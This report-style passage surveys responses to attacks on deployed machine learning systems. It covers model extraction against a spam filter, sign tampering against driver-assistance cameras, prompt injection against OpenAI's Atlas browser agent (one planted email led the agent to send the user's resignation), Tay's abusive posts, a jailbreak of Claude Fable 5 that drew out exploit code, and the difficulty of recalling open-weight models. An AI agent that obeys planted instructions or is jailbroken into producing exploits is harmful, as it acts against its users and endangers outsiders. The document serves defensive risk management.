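In September 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented a model extraction attack on the email spam filter that Proofpoint sells to companies. The filter wrote its scores into each message's hidden headers, and an attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the scoring model. The attacker could then study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that scored well.

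The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes the copied model and its use, so a flaw in a learned model can evidently be listed there. Cylance's flaw was arguably easier to exploit, but it had no entry when the CERT Coordination Center published its note, so a company that searched only the catalogue at that point would have missed it.

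Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affected every version of the email protection product but gives it a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. The company argued that attackers would rarely succeed because it updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers also used a newer scoring engine that adapted to each recipient in real time. An attacker could not use a copy of the older model to predict how the newer one would treat a message.

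The severity score is less reassuring than it looks because it covers the leaked scores but not the malicious emails that might get through as a result. Its components record a small loss of confidential information and no effect on the integrity of any system. Proofpoint may have been right that few such emails would get through, but the severity score is not evidence of that.

Proofpoint did not announce retraining. It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses, because the automatic replies to such mail could carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also choose to stop writing the scores into headers, which the company said would not make the filter less effective.

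The repair was sensible because it dealt with the source of the leak, but it left customers to apply it themselves. Proofpoint's advice came at least six months after the researchers' presentation and included no tests of the new settings. It is not known how many customers changed their settings, or whether anyone used the attack on a real target.

### Old cameras left as they were

Researchers at the security company McAfee spent 18 months studying attacks on driver-assistance camera systems. They found that a small piece of tape could make a Mobileye camera misread a 35 mph speed limit sign as 85 mph. In two 2016 Teslas, the cruise control could use that reading to set its speed. When a researcher switched on the cruise control, the car began to accelerate, and he braked well before it reached 85 mph.

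The attack worked only with older hardware, and only if the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. The researchers described the danger as largely academic. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's response that such a change could fool human drivers too, and that the camera was meant to assist a driver, not replace one.

Mobileye's second argument is stronger than its first. The researchers had looked for changes that would leave the sign easy for a person to read, and a driver who did misread it would probably still question an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road. But an attentive driver can brake, as the researcher did. The main compensating control was therefore the human driver, and it depended on the driver staying alert while the car handled its own speed.

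Mobileye had taken a similar position on an earlier test, in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project false road signs. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool a driver-assistance system. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that Mobileye did not count this as "spoofing", because it defined the term by how a human would be expected to treat the input. An organisation that uses such a definition may fail to record a finding even when the system behaves dangerously.

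McAfee told Tesla about the speed-limit flaw in late September 2019 and Mobileye a few days later. By the time McAfee published its findings in February 2020, neither company had announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions handled the altered signs correctly. McAfee tried one in a 2020 vehicle and could not fool it, but described its testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

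In effect, both companies accepted the risk in older cars and waited for owners to replace them. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable set-up and says their owners could not easily upgrade the hardware. Based on shipments, up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes may have had the same generation of camera chip. However, nobody had tested the other makes, and many of them may never have let the camera influence the car's speed.

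An easier fix for Tesla might have been to program the cruise control to ask the driver before accepting a sudden increase from 35 to 85, without retraining the camera's model. Tesla did not reply to Beene's questions, so it is unclear whether its engineers considered this.

### Repeated hardening of a browser agent

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. In its agent mode, the model could click, type and complete tasks on websites for the user, so malicious websites could try to feed it instructions. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent at launch could not run code, download files or use saved passwords, and users could keep it logged out of their accounts.

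Fortune (2025) reported that within two days users were posting successful prompt injections, including one that planted content on the clipboard. On 28 October, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. The company did not link this change to the demonstration, but it blocks much the same route of attack.

A larger repair followed in December. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model, by trial and error, to attack the browser agent. The attacking model tests each malicious instruction in a simulator, then revises it using a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outside attackers cannot see this reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find new attacks before they did.

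In one test of OpenAI's Atlas agent, the user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on successful attacks, much as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini, and used records of the attacks to improve the safeguards around it. The company released the new version to all Atlas users.

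OpenAI did not publish success rates from before or after the repair, or say how long it took or whether the new version was worse at ordinary browsing, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked. The browser's release notes did not mention the repair. A company that relied on those notes to decide when to re-validate Atlas would not have known that OpenAI had replaced the model.

OpenAI did not claim to have solved prompt injection, and compared it to online scams, which are unlikely to disappear. It later introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features, including some in Atlas, and an optional Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT for users at higher risk.

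In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its ChatGPT Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to a plan to merge several products into one desktop app. It mentions that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking login details, but does not give this as the reason. The closure is therefore poor evidence that prompt injection forces companies to withdraw agents. The replacement app can log into accounts and download files, so OpenAI has to defend a more powerful agent than the one it launched in October 2025.

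### Tay and the accidental return

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, but Tay composed others itself. Microsoft apologised two days later. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that a group of users had coordinated to exploit the weakness.

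On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted a stream of odd messages, and Microsoft switched it off again. Apparently, nobody had made sure that a test version could not post to the public account. Microsoft never brought Tay back as a public service, and released a more guarded chatbot called Zo that December.

Microsoft's apology did not include a technical explanation of what Tay had learned from its users and what it had merely repeated. This distinction affects the choice of response. Microsoft could have fixed part of the problem in an afternoon by removing the repeat feature, but to fix corrupted learning it would have had to restore an earlier version and control what Tay learned from next.

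### A plan abandoned mainly for other reasons

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, which the phone would compare with a list of codes for known illegal images. Slightly edited versions of a picture would get the same code, so they would match too.

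About two weeks later, a developer published a reconstruction of NeuralHash taken from software already on iPhones. Within hours, another researcher had produced a collision, two unrelated images with the same code. An attacker who could make such images on purpose might send someone innocent-looking pictures in the hope that the system would flag them. Researchers also showed that small edits could change an illegal image's code and so hide it from the system.

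Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash and that the system would act only after about 30 matches. A second matching program on Apple's servers would then check the images, and a person would review them before Apple reported anyone. These were reasonable compensating controls against false accusations, but outsiders had no way to test the second program. The controls also did not address edited images that escaped detection.

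Privacy campaigners also objected that, even if NeuralHash never made a mistake, a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as political posters. Retraining could make collisions rarer but could not prevent this, because the system would still search people's photos for whatever was on the list.

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September, 16 days after the first collision, citing feedback from customers, campaigners and researchers. It abandoned the plan in December 2022. In a letter the following year, it said that scanning private photos could give data thieves new openings and lead to wider surveillance. The collisions probably added to the pressure, but Apple's stated reasons were mostly about privacy and would have applied even to a perfectly robust model, so the case does not show that a company gave up a model because it could not fix an adversarial vulnerability.

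### A suspension ordered by the government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the best available at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was meant for general use, so it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

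Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no details, but that the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak. Anthropic did not think this vulnerability justified withdrawing the models.

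The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code. When Anthropic tested other models, less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

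Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that every known safeguard fails against some prompt, so applying that standard to all developers would stop nearly all new models. It also explained that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon finding was such a case.

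The tests support part of this argument. If other models can produce the same material, suspending one of them does little to stop an attacker who wants it. But although other models could match the examples in Amazon's report, someone using the same technique might have got more out of Fable 5. Three days after launch, it might have been reasonable to suspend such a capable model while investigators found out. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer, and neither statement includes the government's assessment.

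Anthropic trained a better classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but gave no figure for new variations on the technique. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

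The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 could return first, despite being less protected, because a small, known group would be using it. Neither the company nor the government has explained in these statements whether the new classifier, the review of the evidence or something else persuaded officials to lift the order.

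Afterwards, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many different harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes and how easily people can discover it. Most scoring systems that security teams use lack the first criterion. That criterion suits a model whose misuse harms outsiders, because an attacker can often switch to another model. It matters little for the invented bank, because thieves who want its customers' money have to fool the bank's own classifier.

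### How to take a model out of use

These cases show how much can go wrong between deciding to withdraw a model and taking it out of use. Suppose the bank's fallback is now good enough and the head of fraud operations decides to withdraw the classifier.

Staff first need to find every system that depends on the classifier. The inventory should list the main ones, but it may be out of date. Logs show which programs have requested a score from the classifier in the past few months, and these may include one that produces a forgotten monthly report. If there is time, staff can switch the classifier off for ten minutes at a quiet hour, with people ready to review payments, and see what breaks.

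Withdrawing a model can also affect developers who get it through another company. Vercel, which gives software developers access to models from several suppliers, had to tell its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return. It pointed them to Anthropic's other models. Developers who had already tested one of these could switch quickly, but others would have to choose between an interrupted service and an untested model.

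The staff then have to check what each dependent system does when it receives no score. Some will hold the payment, some will let it through, and some will repeat the request until they overload the network. Letting payments through would remove the bank's protection without anyone having decided to remove it. The bank should set this behaviour before switching to the fallback and, if there is time, send the fallback a small share of payments first to see whether the reviewers can keep up.

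When a withdrawal is less urgent, the owner can give people time to move. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days and told workplace administrators to find out who was using the Atlas browser, warn them, check that a replacement was available and update any instructions that mentioned Atlas. It also warned that Atlas might stop receiving security updates. The bank can't allow a month if it is withdrawing a model because of a serious attack in progress, so it should prepare this sort of notice in advance.

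Someone also has to confirm that the old model has stopped. Copies may still be running in a backup data centre, a mobile app or a product that another department sells. The bank can send test payments through each route and check that the fallback, not the classifier, handled them.

After withdrawing the model, the bank should keep its parameters, settings, training data and logs, because the model team needs the exact version to reproduce the attack and later to check whether the repaired version resists it. The bank should store them on a system with no connection to live payments and restrict who can open them. The logs are easy to lose because many systems delete them automatically after a few weeks. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy harmed its relations with customers. The bank would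 also need a time limit on keeping this data, since it includes records of people's payments.

On the day she withdraws the model, the head of fraud operations should write down the conditions for returning it to service. These might require that the cause has been diagnosed, that the model has passed the adaptive tests and that the head of model risk agrees. Without written conditions, pressure to restart the model will grow with the backlog of payments. Once the conditions are met, the model can return in stages, beginning with small payments, while staff keep the fallback ready. If a regulator ordered the withdrawal under its legal powers, the bank will also need to ask early what evidence that regulator expects.

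Tay's return shows why the bank should revoke the old classifier's access to live systems as well as switching it off. If a tester then starts it by mistake, it cannot affect those systems.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these steps depend on the owner controlling the copies in use. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, so users can run complete copies on their own computers without connecting to the developer. The developer can't switch off or replace those copies, and usually can't find out where they are.

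Removing a model's original download page stops some new users but doesn't remove existing copies. People may have posted the files on other websites, where new users can still find them. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA language models, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people kept sharing them.

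Users also alter many of the copies they download, by fine-tuning them for a particular job, combining them with other models or compressing them to run on cheaper computers, and then publish the results under new names. A backdoor in the original may survive any of these changes. A developer that searched every public website for exact copies would still miss the altered ones, and even if it found them, it might not be able to tell which still had the backdoor.

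Changing the licence does not solve the problem. If the licence's terms allow it, a developer can forbid further use of the old version, and a law-abiding company may comply. But the developer must legally enforce the ban against each user, and it cannot identify most of them.

Once a model's parameters are public, how much a repaired version helps depends on whom the flaw harms. If a backdoor or prompt injection puts users at risk, most of them will want the repaired version and will install it if they hear about it. The developer can publish a warning, mark the old files as unsafe and provide a replacement. If the flaw is a jailbreak, the people most likely to exploit it already have the model and good reason to keep the vulnerable copy. They can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it and delete any input filter that runs on their own computers. Developers therefore have to test for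 this kind of misuse before they publish the parameters.

When the bank uses an open-weight model, it should record where it got the model and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When a developer announces a flaw in a version, staff can then search the bank's computers for that version's fingerprint. They should also record which downloaded model each fine-tuned version came from, because fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

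Developers differ in how easily they can update deployed copies. Cylance could update installed copies of its software whenever they connected to its servers. Mobileye's older cameras were harder to update, although a carmaker can ask owners to bring their vehicles in. The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to the downloaded copies and no list of who has them.

### Comparing the cases

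The table compares the main responses and what the owners or researchers published about them.

| Case | Main response | Time taken | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Tampering check and changes to the model | Three days on the company's servers; more than seven weeks for the home edition | Outside test requested by the owner, with no sample size |
| Proofpoint | New settings for customers to apply | At least six months from presentation to advice | No test results in the advice |
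| Mobileye | Risk accepted in older cars | No repair planned more than four months after disclosure | Very limited outside test of a newer camera |
| Atlas | Adversarial training and stronger safeguards | Two months from launch to the December update | Internal testing, with no success rates |
| Tay | Withdrawal | Less than a day | No technical account of the flaw |
| Apple's photo matching | Cancellation before launch | 16 days to postpone; 15 more months to abandon | None, because the system never launched |
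| Fable 5 | Government-ordered suspension, then a retrained classifier | 19 days out of use | Government testers, as reported by the owner |

The owners acted fastest where they controlled the running copies. Microsoft, Anthropic and Cylance could change the copies on their own servers within hours or days. Repairs took longer to reach home computers and customers' email settings, and the old cameras may never have received any. The severity of the flaw seems to explain less. The rude chatbot was withdrawn within a day and the car that accelerated by itself was not, although the car was more dangerous. Seven cases are far too few to establish a rule, but a manager could reasonably ask before deployment how long it would take to change every copy.

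None of the owners published attack success rates from before and after the repair, measured by independent testers who could adapt their attacks. These cases therefore don't show whether retraining works better than a filter or new settings, or what would have happened under a different response. Perhaps nobody would have been harmed if Anthropic had been free to keep Fable 5 running while it improved the classifier, but nobody can check this because the model was suspended.

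Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations retrain vulnerable models and 80 succeed. If the public hears about 5% of the successes and half of the failures, it will hear about four successes and ten failures. Anyone counting public cases would conclude that retraining works 29% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The public success rate could instead be too high if companies advertise good repairs and hide bad ones.

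Researchers also choose targets they can obtain. Ashkenazy said that he and his colleague picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download, after they had failed to obtain a rival product. Models that run inside a company, and that outside researchers cannot access, are much less likely to appear in the record. None of the seven cases involves a bank's fraud classifier, and a bank that had repaired one would have good reason not to disclose how the old version failed, because the details could help thieves.

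## What practitioners report doing

Surveys and interviews can reach organisations whose vulnerable models never become public cases. Researchers have mostly asked them whether they worry about attacks and feel prepared, and much less about what happened to a model after someone found a flaw in it.

### How prepared organisations say they are

The best-known interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before chatbots and agents were common. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all of whom worked at Microsoft, spoke to 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person.

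Of 28 organisations asked about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, and three government bodies did not give a usable answer. Only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried more about phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

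When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, which is how thieves attack the invented bank. The researchers suspected that publicity about Tay had made poisoning seem more important. (The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one, so there is a small error somewhere.)

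Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits already resisted attacks, and some organisations expected their suppliers to deal with the problem. These assumptions are dangerous because they give people a reason not to test their models.

Kumar and colleagues found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model. They also did not know how an owner could confirm that the patched version worked as well as the old one and no longer had the weakness. Owners can now partly confirm this through adaptive testing and comparisons between versions. MITRE has also built ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, much like the one Kumar and colleagues requested.

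The 25 organisations were not a random sample. Most worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, most were based in the United States or Europe, and none was a startup. Organisations outside security-sensitive fields may well have been even less prepared. Even if the sample had been random, the true share without the right tools could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 96%.

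Later studies had different samples but similar results. Grosse and colleagues' *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which covers 139 practitioners, found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This means that many will start preparing only after an attack.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies. In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to adversarial machine learning and its tools as a major obstacle. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners and concluded that they put getting the product to work ahead of security. More training would help with the lack of exposure but not much with the low priority given to security, because a developer who knows how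 to test a model still needs time to do it.

Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own recent online survey, but it had only 12 participants, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant effect.

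This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran six tests on the same 12 people. If background had no effect on concern, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time. The p-value for work experience in machine learning was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it hardly shows that such experience makes no difference. The survey's hypotheses concern attitudes, training and policies, not what organisations did with vulnerable models.

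### Different meanings of "defence"

Survey answers are hard to compare when respondents use the same words differently. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 interviews in which participants often mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security problems. Thirteen participants mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary security measure such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that would protect a model from adversarial attack. A survey that asked only "Do you defend your models?" might therefore have recorded 13 positive answers, including five from people who had named only ordinary security measures.

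The confusion can also hide good practice. Some developers had built defences into their models without thinking of them as security measures. For example, the bank's model team might remove an easily manipulated feature to improve accuracy, then tell a researcher that it had done nothing about adversarial attacks.

One participant described common criminals who exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. His company might record these cases as ordinary fraud, and a survey about adversarial attacks would then miss them.

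### Whether ordinary security processes are enough

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether organisations could handle AI vulnerabilities with the processes they already used for software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants, who came from industry, universities, law and government, thought organisations mostly could. They thought the existing systems for numbering flaws, scoring them and coordinating their disclosure were probably broad enough, and that a separate set for AI was not justified. But they warned organisations not to give this work to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

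If a model's owner constantly retrains it, a flaw may disappear by itself, along with any evidence that it existed. If an organisation fine-tunes a model separately for many devices, an attack that works on one copy may fail on another, and so may a repair.

It can be unclear what counts as an attack. A person who wears sunglasses may be trying to fool a face recognition system or may just be out in the sun. A bank customer who splits a large payment in two might be a thief avoiding the fraud classifier or an honest person tired of having payments delayed. The bank needs to decide which behaviour its tests should treat as an attack, or two teams could report very different success rates for the same classifier.

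Because models are difficult to repair, Musser and colleagues expected organisations to leave more systems with known vulnerabilities in use and rely on controls around them. They also asked how an organisation should choose between taking a vulnerable system offline and running it with such controls. The bank's head of fraud operations faces this decision, but the workshop produced no procedure for making it. Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for weighing security against performance.

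Their recommendations were mostly about preparation:

- Organisations should consider security throughout a model's life and experiment with extending their existing processes to AI.
- They should share information about attacks in a setting where they trust one another.
- People should generally know when a model is helping to make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan.
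- Regulators should explain how existing security rules apply to AI, and governments should fund research and places to test models.

Participants disagreed about how much organisations should disclose, and many opposed publishing every vulnerability. They saw no immediate need to change anti-hacking laws.

The workshop is good evidence of what informed people thought in 2022, but it did not measure what organisations did. It was also not fully independent of the earlier interviews, because Kumar helped organise it.

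### What people told NIST

NIST has consulted practitioners more recently while preparing its draft Cyber AI Profile. For an August 2025 session on securing AI systems, its team reviewed published guidance from Google, MITRE, OWASP, the software company Databricks and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and scored how heavily it emphasised each group of security outcomes, from 0 to 1. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) reports scores of 0.92 for risk assessment, 0.13 for carrying out a recovery plan, 0.06 for assigning responsibilities and 0.02 for limiting the effects of an incident.

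NIST produced these scores only to start a discussion, so the exact numbers mean little. But the difference is large, and the draft Profile has much the same imbalance.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists what its staff learned from sessions in which participants discussed the scores and answered anonymous polls. Organisations were under pressure to adopt AI quickly but had not settled who was responsible for its risks. People lacked a common vocabulary and strongly needed guidance on risk assessment. The need for guidance is surprising because risk assessment was already one of the most heavily covered subjects. Perhaps practitioners could find plenty of lists of possible attacks but little help in working out which ones mattered to them.

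NIST also heard that security staff and AI staff had little training in common and used different terms. Kumar and colleagues had described much the same gap six years earlier.

The draft then attracted more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April session, describes the main complaints about the draft's priorities and wording. Many outcomes had only the note "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous. Some feared that it hid places where AI changes the risk. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards, including tests that a system must pass after recovery. Such tests would help the bank decide when a retrained classifier can return to normal use.

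NIST preferred to replace the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is clearer, but it gives organisations no further help.

Commenters also found the draft's priority levels confusing. A manager might struggle to get money for work the organisation urgently needed if NIST had given it the lowest priority. NIST preferred to remove the priorities, partly because a hospital and a shop have different needs. That would avoid misleading anyone, but each organisation would have to do more of the ranking itself.

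People who attend NIST sessions or comment on a draft are likely to care more about security than most. NIST also did not publish how many comments raised each theme, so a listed complaint could have come from hundreds of people or only a few. The comments are therefore better evidence of what is difficult than of how many organisations find it difficult.

### After somebody finds a flaw

At the January 2026 workshop, CAISI said it had reported security vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies. The companies had fixed all of them, according to NIST's slides.

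This is encouraging, but the companies are large and have strong reasons to listen to a government tester. In its slides, CAISI gave no repair times or attack success rates and did not distinguish changes to a model from changes to the software around it. Some of the flaws may have been ordinary software bugs.

A more useful survey would ask each organisation about the most recent vulnerability found in one of its models. It could cover what the attacker was able to do, how the organisation responded, how long the response took, how often the attack worked before and after it, and whether the model was still in use a year later. Asking about a particular event would reduce the confusion over terms, although organisations might answer only if promised anonymity.

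### How real attackers behave

Practitioners may have a good reason to worry less than researchers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, whereas researchers often study mathematically sophisticated ones. To compute a gradient, an attacker normally needs the model's parameters or a good copy of the model, but a thief can change a payment's payee and try again without either.

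Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also studied the commercial phishing detector described in NIST's taxonomy. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples. They report that most of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and that the deliberate evasions they found used tricks known for decades.

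Their second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries to learn how a model behaves. Later layers combine machine learning with other methods. The final decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. Someone who can fool one of the models in a laboratory may still fail against the whole system.

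The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking.

Both costs matter to the bank. In the earlier example, each blocked payment costs a thief a $40 account. If he needed 320 failed attempts to find a reliable disguise, he would spend $12,800 on accounts and need 26 thefts of $500 to recover it. The bank could therefore make the attack unprofitable by detecting the new disguise quickly, even if it could not stop him from finding one.

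Academic papers on adversarial machine learning seldom calculate costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 such papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

The main weakness in their argument is that gradient attacks could happen without anyone recognising them. A disguised payment looks the same in the bank's records whether a thief found it by calculation or by luck. The incident database is also a poor source of evidence, because it relies on public reports and, as Musser and colleagues note, mostly covers accidental failures and misuse. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove their claim.

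More recent work gives this claim some support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection systems, whose parameters outsiders cannot normally see, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new evidence about real attackers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks sent to commercial image classifiers over the internet work less well than research papers suggest. Published success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries may therefore overstate the risk to a company whose model runs on its own servers.

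Public attacks on language models also fit the argument. Early attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser used planted instructions, and people in the competitions described earlier succeeded by writing and revising text. But simple attacks may be over-represented in the reports because they are easier for users to try and describe in public.

Attackers can search systematically without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a method in which the attacker makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that work best. Google DeepMind's swarm of AI agents likewise improved its attacks by studying earlier attempts. As such tools become cheaper, a criminal with little expertise may be able to run a search that once needed a skilled team.

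The bank should therefore test simple methods first, then use an automated tool to vary them. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common.
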